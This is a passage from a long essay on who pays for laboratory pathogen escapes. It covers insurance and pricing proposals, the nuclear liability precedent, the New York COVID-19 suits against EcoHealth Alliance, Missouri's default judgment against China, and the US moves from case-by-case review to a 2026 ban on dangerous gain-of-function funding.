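The government's own study, by Gryphon Scientific, did not end the argument. It put numbers on the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) suggested counting the expected damage from an accident as part of a project's cost. Funders already compare projects with vague benefits by asking whether the science is worth the money, so reviewers could go on judging as they always have.

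Suppose two flu projects each cost $1 million, but one also exposes the public to an expected $2 million of harm. Reviewers currently see the same cost for both. Under the proposal, the riskier project would cost $3 million and would have to be three times as good as the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the current system as a hidden subsidy for risky research, since the public bears the risk without compensation.

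They offered two ways to set the price. In one, the law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents in this kind of research and require them to buy insurance, and the premium would be the price. In the other, a public body would estimate the expected damage and charge the laboratory for it, and the money would go to the agencies that would respond to a disaster. Either way, they wanted the government to raise research budgets to match, so that science as a whole would not shrink. At first the rules would cover only the research affected by the 2014 funding pause.

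Insurance has to be compulsory because laboratories could not pay the damages from a disaster of this size and would not choose to buy cover. Many universities carry their own risks instead of insuring them. That makes sense for a chemical burn, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it may also mean the university's financial planners never look at the dangerous project.

### A price for one project

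The 2016 paper explains how to calculate a charge but does not calculate one. The charge would be the expected number of deaths multiplied by the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies used roughly that figure in 2016.

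A pandemic that killed 23 million people would then count as a loss of $230 trillion. The annual charge depends on who is right about the chance of one:

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per year | Charge for the full harm | Premium if liability stops at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | $230 billion | $10 million |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | $23 billion | $1 million |
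| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | $7,000 | 30 cents |

For a three-year project, the full charge would be $69 billion using Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of the risk and about $21,000 using Fouchier's. The first sum is about twice the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health at the time and would stop anyone from doing the research, while the second is too small to notice. Using a lower value of life for poorer countries, as many economists would, might cut the first figure tenfold, but it would still be prohibitive.

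So pricing does not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie argued in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), a later version of the proposal, that an uncertain number is still better than an unstated one because people can see what they disagree about. They are right about that, and a charge would also force an official to choose a number and defend it, which P3CO never did. But the official would face pressure from the scientists who had to pay. An insurer would have a profit motive to resist that pressure, while a public body would not, as Farquhar and colleagues concede.

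### Would an insurer take the risk?

Insurers price risks from past losses, but there are hardly any from laboratory escapes. Farquhar and colleagues answer that insurers already cover terrorism and cyberattacks, where the past is also a poor guide. The obstacle may be the small market, since building a model of laboratory escapes could cost more than the few laboratories concerned would ever pay in premiums. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that the government subsidise the model.

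Past accidents may also become a worse guide to future risk. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the amount of biological work and bring in hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. These newcomers would be the hardest groups to insure and also the easiest to overlook.

Competition can also make premiums too low. When several insurers bid for a risk that none of them understands, the one that underestimates it most offers the lowest price and wins, which economists call the winner's curse. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to know about this and charge more to compensate, but that is hard when risk estimates differ by a factor of millions. An insurer that a pandemic would bankrupt also has little reason to consider losses beyond its own capital, so it is judgment-proof in the same way as the laboratory.

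No private company could pay for a pandemic, so both versions of the proposal include a cap on liability. The last column of the table shows the effect of a $10 billion cap. On the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the premium would be $1 million a year, which a valuable project might be able to pay but a marginal one could not. But $10 billion is less than 0.005% of the harm in the example, so the premium would reflect almost none of the risk.

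A capped premium could still improve safety a good deal. The institute in the opening example had $50 million in assets and turned down a safety measure. If it had to insure for the full $10 billion, and its insurer priced the risk accurately, the measure would save it $10 million in premiums, so the institute would buy it.

That depends on the insurer knowing what goes on in the laboratory. But if premiums rise after an accident, staff have a reason to hide accidents, and the records are already poor. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of a reported accident. Reporting an accident would then not raise a laboratory's premium, but the insurer would have to ignore some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. It could still set premiums according to equipment, training and inspections. That may be a reasonable compromise, though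 it makes the insurer look more like a regulator.

Insurance might also make laboratories careless, since the insurer would pay for accidents. The usual remedy is to make the laboratory pay the first part of any claim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that scientists would have enough reason to be careful regardless of who paid, because they would suffer in other ways if their experiment killed members of the public.

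### Who would receive the money

Liability insurance pays only what the laboratory owes. With it, the neighbour in the torn-glove example would have a defendant able to pay, but would still have to trace the virus to the laboratory. The shopkeeper would still get nothing unless the new law also covered purely financial losses. Farquhar and colleagues say the law would have to list the kinds of harm it covered, and suggest that it might include damage to health but exclude lost tourism.

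In an earlier post on the idea, Cotton-Barratt proposed that laboratories be liable only for the direct consequences of their work, such as the release of a virus. They would be liable for a leak or a theft like the one alleged in the anthrax case, but not if a stranger read the published paper and made the virus independently.

A charge set by a public body could include the danger of deliberate misuse, along with closed shops and illness abroad, because nobody would have to prove which project had caused which harm. This is a substantial advantage, since Gryphon found that the risk from deliberate misuse was at least as large as the risk from accidents. But the money would go to government agencies, so even a charge that gave laboratories the right incentives could leave every victim uncompensated unless the government also promised to pay them.

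### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised similar problems in the 1950s. Insurers thought that the losses from a bad reactor accident could exceed their capital, and they had no past losses to use in calculating a premium. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy as much insurance as insurers would sell and limited their liability beyond that amount.

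The scheme now has two layers. Each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further costs. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

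The scheme's main test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly began paying the living costs of families who had left the area. A 1981 settlement provided $20 million for the economic losses of people and businesses within 25 miles. Many of them had lost only money, as had the farmers with healthy animals in the Pirbright case, but those farmers received nothing. The payments stayed well within the scheme's first layer, so the second layer has not yet been tested.

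Farquhar and colleagues doubt that collecting contributions from operators after a disaster would work smoothly, because operators would not have to set the money aside in advance and the whole industry would owe a great deal when it could least afford it. They prefer catastrophe bonds, for which investors put up the money beforehand. The investors earn interest in ordinary years and lose their capital if the disaster happens. A bond would guarantee payment up to its value, but investors, like insurers, would need an estimate of the risk.

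A pool does give operators a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, because they may have to pay for one another's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Virologists could do the same, and they might judge a colleague's precautions better than an insurance company would.

The pool itself would be much harder to copy. The United States has more than 90 large reactors, and each earns enough from electricity that it could conceivably pay $158 million. Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world enhance potential pandemic pathogens. If all of them paid the same amount, they would raise about $1.9 billion, and few universities could afford their share. A larger pool would have to include thousands of ordinary level 3 laboratories, which would reasonably object to paying for experiments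 they do not do.

A reactor accident is also easy to trace, and most of the damage stays within a region. After a pandemic, the members of the pool would dispute whether a laboratory had caused it. They would have billions of dollars at stake, and some would employ the virologists best placed to determine the cause.

### Government laboratories and laboratories abroad

Compulsory insurance would do little to change the incentives of federal laboratories. The US government generally insures itself, and a premium that one agency paid to another would only move money within the government. Strict liability would not apply to these laboratories unless Congress amended the Federal Tort Claims Act.

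A charge could work better there if it came out of the laboratory's own research budget. The settlement with Maureen Stevens probably cost Fort Detrick nothing, but it would have had to pay an annual charge for holding anthrax even in years when nothing went wrong.

Private laboratories can ignore conditions attached to federal grants, but they could not ignore a law requiring insurance. Epstein was not sure that any private company does this kind of work, but he told Undark that any that does is largely unregulated. He named closer scrutiny by liability insurers as one possible remedy, alongside new legislation and wider use of existing regulations.

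Compulsory insurance could also push the work to a country that doesn't require it. The virus could still reach the country the work had left, whose regulators would no longer have any say over the research. Farquhar and colleagues think that most scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that the top journals refuse papers without proof of insurance. That could influence academics, who need to publish, but not a company or a military programme that keeps its results secret. Fouchier restarted work in 2013 while Kawaoka waited for American rules, which also suggests that one country's rules may not stop research elsewhere.

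Foreign victims could be left with nothing even if the laboratory was insured. In October 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* which country's courts would decide a case about an infection that had crossed borders, and whose policy would pay. It added that one company may now supply an AI model, another the biological material and a third the laboratory. Each could argue that another's insurer should pay, much as the institute and Merial each blamed somebody else for the drains.

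### Do laboratories respond to liability?

All of this assumes that people who run laboratories take more care when accidents cost them more. The assumption is reasonable, but hardly anyone has tested it on them. In May 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* (Anderson, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), which treats lawsuits as one tool for reducing the risks of this research. The study describes existing knowledge as limited, both about what safety incentives liability creates for life scientists and their institutions and about whether those incentives change what researchers do.

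Supporters of insurance therefore have to rely on evidence from other fields. Farquhar and colleagues cite findings that liability has improved safety in workplaces and medicine, and risk management in non-profit organisations and government agencies. Hospitals may be the closest comparison to a university laboratory, since both employ highly trained people who dislike outside interference. But hospitals often face lawsuits, while only a handful of people have ever sued a laboratory over an escape.

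Compulsory insurance might influence that virologist more than the threat of a lawsuit does, because the premium would be due every year. The head of the laboratory would see it fall with a better isolator or disappear with a safer strain. This would work only if insurers charged careful laboratories less, and nobody has yet offered such a policy for research on potential pandemic pathogens.

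## 2019 to 2026: the COVID-19 lawsuits

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, hardly anyone had sued over a laboratory escape. Since 2020, claimants have filed almost 30 suits over the pandemic against China and Chinese institutions, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). In New York, survivors and bereaved families also sued EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They alleged that the virus had leaked from the institute. Judges dismissed their suits without deciding whether the virus had leaked.

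Nobody has established where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came from. It may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped during research there. By mid-2025 US intelligence agencies were split. The FBI favoured a research-related origin with moderate confidence, and the CIA and the Department of Energy favoured one with low confidence. Several other agencies leaned towards natural infection, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group reported that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information it requested.

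### Three suits against a funder

EcoHealth studied coronaviruses in bats to find out which ones might infect people. The NIH paid for the work, and between 2014 and 2019 EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute. According to one complaint, the institute's share for 2019 was a little over $76,000.

Kathleen McKinniss and seven others, most of them representing relatives who had died, sued in October 2022. They alleged that Peter Daszak, then EcoHealth's president, and the virologist Ralph Baric had enhanced a bat virus and carelessly released it from the Wuhan institute. Judge Sherri Eisenpress of the Rockland County Supreme Court, a New York trial court, dismissed all thirteen claims in September 2023. The plaintiffs then offered more documents about the virus's origin. In *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024), Eisenpress ruled that the documents would have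 made no difference, because she had found that EcoHealth owed the plaintiffs no duty and better evidence of a leak could not create one.

Susan Heath, a Colorado woman whose husband died of COVID-19 in October 2021, sued EcoHealth in a federal court in New York. Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the suit in December 2024, and the Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), an order that does not bind later courts. Heath's lawyers took the case to the US Supreme Court in December 2025 (*Certificate of Service*, 2025). America's Frontline Doctors, a group that had campaigned against COVID-19 vaccines, filed a brief supporting her in January 2026 (*Certificate of Service*, 2026). Her case had poor prospects at the Supreme Court because both of her claims rested on New York law, which New York's own courts have final authority to interpret.

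Jenny Golden and others sued in New York's state courts and lost their appeal in September 2025 (Appellate Division, First Department, *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). The state's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in May 2026 (New York Court of Appeals, *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc*, 2026). That refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it left in place the First Department's ruling, which New York's trial judges generally have to follow unless the appeals court for their own area has ruled otherwise. Golden therefore matters more for future cases than Heath does.

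In all three cases the judges assumed that the claimants' facts were true, as Widgery had done with the Surrey auctioneers. The First Department was particularly careful to stay out of the scientific dispute. The trial judge in Golden had taken judicial notice (accepted without evidence) that governments and scientists disagreed about the virus's origin. On appeal, the First Department declined to take notice even of that disagreement, because it thought the question too complex to approach without experts. Months earlier, in *Matter of SARS-CoV-2 v Eco Health Alliance Inc* (2025), it had also refused to take notice of a congressional report on the pandemic that the claimants wanted it to consider.

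### A duty to 770 million people

New York judges rely partly on policy to decide whether a duty of care exists. They consider what the parties and society would reasonably expect, how many claims would follow, and whether the defendant would end up as an insurer for everybody. Eisenpress calculated that a duty in McKinniss would extend to more than 770 million people, the number known to have caught the virus by then. She also feared that such a duty would discourage research needed to prevent future pandemics.

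A second trial judge, James McCormack, reached the same result in *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2023). He wrote that the claimants had no connection with EcoHealth, or else "the same connection as EcoHealth had with every other person on Earth". The claimants pointed out that the time limit for suing was about to expire and no flood of claims had arrived. McCormack answered that people were still falling ill, and that each new wave might restart the time limit. A single victory would probably also have attracted many more claimants.

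This is the floodgates argument from the Pirbright cases, where the English farmers' losses were mostly financial. The New York judges applied it even to claimants who had fallen ill or lost relatives, and counted the number of other victims against them.

New York law also differs from Florida law. In the anthrax case, Florida's highest court held that a laboratory owes the public a duty of care because the danger is foreseeable. The Second Circuit quoted a New York rule that foreseeability "alone, does not define duty" and only determines how far an existing duty extends. Heath asked the federal judges to refer the question to New York's highest court, as the judges in the anthrax case had done in Florida, but they refused. They had a reasonable ground for treating her case differently, since the Florida defendants had kept the anthrax themselves, whereas EcoHealth had not run the Wuhan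 laboratory.

### Control over the laboratory

New York law seldom holds one person liable for another's carelessness. It can do so if the defendant actually controlled the other person, as an employer controls an employee, or had a special relationship with the victim, as a railway has with its passengers, because such a defendant is in the best position to prevent the harm. Rochon relied on a 2001 case in which relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for carelessly marketing and distributing the guns. The relatives lost, partly because the connection between a manufacturer and any particular shooting was remote.

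Heath had alleged, as evidence of carelessness, that EcoHealth had "no oversight and no way of knowing how safe the laboratories were". Rochon read this as an admission that EcoHealth had no control over the Wuhan institute, and therefore no duty. On appeal Heath argued that EcoHealth had engineered viruses itself, but her complaint had alleged only that it paid for research, not that the money went to gain-of-function experiments.

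She also cited a case in which a court held that factories owed a duty to residents whose drinking water they had polluted with PFOA, an industrial chemical. Rochon replied that those manufacturers had discharged the chemical themselves and controlled how they disposed of it.

The control requirement is easier to defend than the argument about numbers, because a funder with no say over a laboratory's safety cabinets can do little about them. But it gives funders a reason not to oversee safety. A funder that inspects a laboratory, insists on precautions and reserves the right to stop an experiment appears to have more control, and so faces more legal risk, than one that only sends money. In Vega, a former EcoHealth employee said in a written declaration that he had warned Daszak about safety at some foreign laboratories. McCormack dismissed this as one man's opinion, offered for use in another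 case.

Government funders, however, can penalise an organisation for failing to monitor the labs it funds. In January 2025, the US health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, partly because it had failed to monitor the Wuhan institute adequately. EcoHealth relied largely on government grants, so the ban was probably a more serious threat to it than any of these lawsuits.

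### An injury shared with everyone

The claimants in Golden also sued for public nuisance, which is substantial interference with a public right, such as public health or the use of a street. A private person can sue for it only after suffering a special injury, one different in kind from everybody else's. This rule leaves lawsuits over harms to the whole community mostly to public officials.

Physical injury usually counts as a special injury. In a case that McCormack discussed, a man shot in a robbery had been allowed to sue the companies that made and sold the gun. The Appellate Division, First Department accepted the general rule but held that it did not help the victims of a new virus, because everyone who caught the virus suffered the same kind of injury, differing only in degree.

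It is odd to call the difference between a cough and a death one of degree. The court also compared the claimants with other infected people, although the pandemic harmed the wider public in many ways unrelated to infection. Losing a mother is a different kind of harm from missing a term of school. McCormack was less certain about this point and relied more on the fact that nobody could tell what EcoHealth had contributed to the claimants' illnesses. Under the First Department's reasoning, a victim of a small outbreak might have a nuisance claim that a victim of a pandemic would not.

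### Is it abnormally dangerous to enhance a pathogen?

Strict liability would have spared the claimants from proving carelessness. New York judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors, none of which is decisive. They come from the American Law Institute's second restatement of the law of accidents:

- there is a high risk of some harm
- the harm is likely to be great
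- reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- the activity is not in common use
- the place is inappropriate for it
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community

In Golden, the court applied these factors to EcoHealth's role, which was to provide money. The judges wrote that the issue was the defendants' conduct, not whether the virus was dangerous. The claimants had not explained how "mere funding" created a high risk that reasonable care could not eliminate. This reasoning easily defeats a claim against a funder, but it would be harder to apply to a laboratory that enhances potential pandemic pathogens.

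On the first factor, such a laboratory could point to its record. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of 0.2% a year, a typical level 3 laboratory would go about 500 years between infections. But under the restatement's commentary, even a slight chance is enough if the possible harm is sufficiently great, as with a nuclear explosion. The second factor clearly favours the claimant, since a flu pandemic could kill millions, and under the same commentary that should offset a good deal of weakness in the first.

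The third factor is the most contested. Rochon and McCormack both reasoned that a claimant who blames an escape on carelessness has implicitly accepted that care would have prevented it. That doesn't quite follow, because claimants who don't yet know what happened routinely allege carelessness and strict liability as alternatives. It is more useful to ask how much risk remains in a well-run laboratory. Fouchier would say almost none, and a defendant would surely call him as a witness. But a defendant who answered the negligence claim by arguing that the virus escaped despite every reasonable precaution would be giving the claimant good evidence on this factor.

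Whether the activity is in common use depends on how a judge describes it. The Second Circuit described it as biomedical research, which thousands of institutions do. If it is instead described as enhancing potential pandemic pathogens, perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do it. The narrower description seems fairer when the claim is about a particular kind of experiment, just as few people would call dynamite safe because construction is common.

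The fifth factor favours the laboratory, because a purpose-built laboratory is the most suitable place for a dangerous virus. A claimant could still argue that level 2 rooms were inappropriate for a virus that needed level 3, or that nobody should do such work in the middle of a large city.

For the last factor, McCormack found that research aimed at having vaccines ready before the next pandemic was worth the risks. He may be right about some of this research, but he reached his conclusion before anyone had presented evidence, and even Gryphon's study had not quantified the benefits. Strict liability would also let valuable research continue and only require the laboratory to pay for the damage.

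A claimant would do better under the American Law Institute's third restatement, which drops the last two factors. Its test is whether a highly significant risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon. The judges in the EcoHealth cases used the older test.

### "Laboratory accidents are rare"

Eisenpress had gone further than the case required when she dismissed the strict liability claim in McKinniss. She wrote that scientific research carries no high degree of risk, that "laboratory accidents are rare", and that safety protocols regularly reduce the danger. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, worried that later judges would read this as a rule that research can never carry strict liability, however reckless the experiment. LASST saw the threat of a lawsuit as one of the few restraints on privately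 funded laboratories.

LASST, an outsider to the case, wrote a friend-of-the-court brief for the McKinniss appeal, which Marc Lipsitch and two other researchers signed. They asked for an opinion that would let future judges examine each research project on its facts. They argued that accidents are more common than people think, that new technology is making them more likely, and that the dangers of some pathogen research almost certainly outweigh its benefits. They did not ask the judges to revive the suit, and LASST noted that politics or hostility to vaccines seemed to be behind some of the litigation.

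The first of these arguments is well supported, because every list of accidents is incomplete and "rare" is a poor description of a danger that thousands of laboratories share. The second is more of a prediction. The third is one side of the dispute between Lipsitch and Kawaoka, so a judge would have been entitled to hear the other side before accepting it.

LASST's own proposal is modest. It would apply strict liability only to work with potential pandemic pathogens at an inappropriate biosafety level. A laboratory that chose the wrong level was probably negligent anyway, so the proposal would mainly help claimants who could show that the level was too low but could not persuade a jury that choosing it was unreasonable. It would not help the victim of a laboratory that chose the right level and had an accident through no fault of its own.

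EcoHealth's side opposed the brief, and in March 2025 the Appellate Division, Second Department rejected it without giving reasons (*McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). LASST had more success in Heath, where the Second Circuit listed it, Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos as friends of the court. The judges did not repeat the remark about rare accidents, but they cited the "common usage and value to the community" of biomedical research in general, the kind of broad language LASST had hoped to prevent. The ruling in Golden, which carries more weight, is confined to funding and comes closer to what LASST wanted.

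### What the operator of a laboratory would face

None of these judges had to decide whether a laboratory is liable for its own leak. Suppose a private institute in New York enhanced a flu virus and let it escape. The institute could not argue that somebody else controlled the laboratory. It would be in a similar position to the factories that polluted the drinking water, and a neighbour who fell ill in the first week would have a good argument that the institute owed the neighbourhood a duty of care. The neighbour could also ask a court to treat the experiment as abnormally dangerous, since Golden leaves that open.

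Some of the reasoning in the EcoHealth cases would still help the institute. If the virus spread worldwide, there would be as many possible claimants as there were against EcoHealth, and a judge who thought that number decisive could refuse to recognise a duty to any of them. The nuisance ruling would apply in full, because the court based it on the similarity of the victims' injuries, not on the defendant's role. A claimant would also have to prove where the virus came from, which the judges in these cases only assumed.

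### Missouri's judgment against China

If a foreign government owns the laboratory, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects that government, and institutions closely connected to it, from suits in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies.

In April 2020, Missouri sued China and eight other defendants, including the Communist Party and the Wuhan institute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* lists Missouri's four claims: public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activity, allowing the virus to spread, and hoarding protective equipment such as masks. A federal appeals court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act covered all nine defendants. It treated the Communist Party as part of the Chinese state because the party in substance governs China, and it found the institute closely enough connected to the government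 to share its protection.

The court found that only the exception for commercial activity applied, and only to the hoarding claim. It applied there because private companies can also buy up masks, and because Missouri had adequately alleged that the hoarding directly affected the United States. The Act also has an exception for injuries and property damage in the United States, but courts have generally required the wrongful act to happen there as well, so a leak in Wuhan would not qualify. The foreign victim in the torn-glove example would probably face a similar barrier if a government ran the laboratory, since most countries give each other some form of immunity.

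China and the other defendants never appeared in court, so in March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered a default judgment against them. By then Missouri had recast its claim as a breach of antitrust law, which forbids monopolies and allows triple damages. Limbaugh accepted an expert's estimate that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and added $123 million for overpriced equipment. He then tripled the total to about $24.5 billion, none of which was for releasing a virus.

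The figure is hard to take seriously as a measure of harm because Limbaugh did not explain how he separated the effect of missing masks from everything else that damaged Missouri's economy, including the state's own decisions. He may also have had no power to triple the award against most of the defendants, because the Act forbids punitive damages against a foreign state itself.

Missouri is unlikely to collect the money, because the law protects a foreign state's property from seizure even more strongly than it protects the state from lawsuits. A court can let Missouri seize Chinese government property only if the property is in commercial use in the United States and the government used it for the hoarding. Farmland, Treasury bonds, and a pork company with private Chinese owners would not qualify. In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the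 defendants, a step the law requires before any seizure.

The Wuhan institute was not among the six, although its property would have been somewhat easier to seize. Missouri had originally notified the institute of the suit by email, which Chinese law does not permit, and the Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that the state may have dropped the institute for that reason.

Mississippi also won a default judgment over hoarding that month, for more than $25 billion. Most of the total came from a $1,000 penalty for each of nearly 21 million masks, gloves and other items. Mississippi will face the same difficulty in collecting the money.

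### The brucellosis release in Lanzhou

Victims of a 2019 accident in China did receive an offer of compensation. That July and August, a factory in the north-western city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine for livestock. Bacteria survived in the factory's exhaust gas, and the wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute, where staff and students began testing positive in November. Brucellosis can cause fever and joint pain that last for months or years. Officials had confirmed more than 3,000 infections by September 2020, and later counts passed 10,000.

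The authorities identified the factory as the source, withdrew its approval to make the vaccine, and announced that compensation would begin in October 2020, without requiring victims to win a lawsuit first. The pattern of infections downwind resembled the one in Sverdlovsk, but this time investigators could inspect the factory within months, and the government was willing to publish what they found.

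Compensation was also easier because brucellosis almost never spreads from person to person. The victims were mostly people who had been near the factory or downwind of it, and their number stopped growing once the exposure ended and testing had identified the existing cases. A large company can pay 10,000 people a modest sum, but paying just $100 to each of the 770 million people in Eisenpress's estimate would cost $77 billion.

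## 2021 to 2026: US policy moves from review to prohibition

No plaintiff in the COVID-19 lawsuits won compensation for a laboratory leak, but suspicion of the Wuhan institute helped change what research the US government would fund. Under the 2017 P3CO framework, officials had decided case by case whether the benefits of enhancing a pandemic pathogen justified the risks. In July 2026 the government ruled out funding the most dangerous experiments.

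### The 2024 policy

Congress, in its spending act for 2023, called for more consistent review of research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The White House science office responded in May 2024 with a single policy to replace P3CO and two others. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), divided risky research into two categories.

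Category 1 was "dual use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. It covered only experiments that involved a listed dangerous microbe or toxin and that experts could reasonably expect to have one of nine results, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment.

Category 2 dealt with pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people. It covered experiments that would make such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, or would bring back an extinct one. It had no list of microbes, so work on a harmless virus counted if scientists could reasonably expect it to produce such a pathogen.

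The scientist in charge made the first assessment. If the funding agency was interested in the proposal, a committee at the scientist's institution decided which category applied, if any, and helped draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The agency then reviewed Category 1 work itself. Category 2 work went to a committee of officials in the agency's parent department who did not report directly to the agency's head. Projects had to satisfy all seven of the committee's criteria, a stricter test than HHS had applied under P3CO.

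Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy still relied on researchers to recognise when it covered their own work, making "investigators and institutions" responsible for identifying risky projects. Agencies could question a project that nobody had flagged, but they did not have to. A scientist who expects months of extra review has an obvious reason to conclude that a project falls outside the rules. P3CO had relied on the funding agency to make a similar judgment.

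### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the order, Trump blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight at home and for funding research in China. He directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the new policy was ready.

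Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had prepared for rules that no longer applied and had no replacement for them. On 18 June the NIH gave them until the end of the month to search all their projects for dangerous work (Elliott, 2025).

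The NIH suspended 40 projects that July. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it a pandemic threat. The 2024 policy had explicitly left it off the Category 1 list. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

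Critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list, because it included almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright told Britschgi that the NIH's virology officials had defied the order by failing to report dozens of projects on bird flu, SARS and MERS (*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, 2025).

Ebright may be right, but confusion over the order's definition could have produced a similar list. The definition includes making any disease agent resistant to treatment, which could easily describe an experiment on drug-resistant tuberculosis. It also requires that the experiment could have "significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define. A cautious official in charge of tuberculosis grants and a relaxed one in charge of flu grants could report very different numbers of projects under the same definition.

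The government then missed its own deadlines. The main policy, due on 2 September 2025, came out almost 11 months late. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised the NIH until that August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he attended, officials mostly disagreed about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

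### The ban of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the U.S. government released a policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the official definition, the ban covers experiments that have both one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent, and the potential for serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include trade losses in an important farm product, so an experiment on foot-and-mouth disease could qualify even though the virus very rarely infects people.

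The policy sorts the research it restricts into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | Allowed after a review board has checked that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
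| Research that could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The ban on countries of concern applies even to harmless experiments. The 2025 order named China as an example, so a grant like the one EcoHealth passed to the Wuhan institute would now be prohibited. For countries with inadequate oversight, the policy lets the funding agency approve high-risk work after an assessment, although Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the rule a prohibition on such work.

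The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten every living thing. Designing a dangerous microbe on a computer is still eligible for funding, unless an institution or person of concern is involved. But a proposal to build the design in a laboratory has to go through the same checks as any other proposal.

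### Who decides

The scientist in charge still judges the project first, now in a signed statement, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might be dangerous, the scientist and a committee at the institution must write a full assessment of its risks and benefits, with a plan for changing the experiment to avoid the seven outcomes.

That assessment goes to a new review board, which serves every federal agency. The P3CO committee had been anonymous and slow. The new board has to publish its members' names, exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and report its recommendations publicly each year. It should normally finish a review within 90 days.

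According to 虎嗅网, Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be able to assess their own work. His claim is largely fair, although the funding agencies set up the board and its recommendations do not formally bind them.

The weak point is still the first step. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) says that scientists and their institutions are responsible for it. Funding agencies must check the statements and look for risky projects that scientists have missed. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous. Even if it audited the full 25% at random, it would miss about three in four wrong statements. This is still a better check than P3CO had, because that committee could not look for projects at all.

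### Reports and penalties

A federally funded scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop the work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report the change, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government can also count a researcher's violation against the whole institution.

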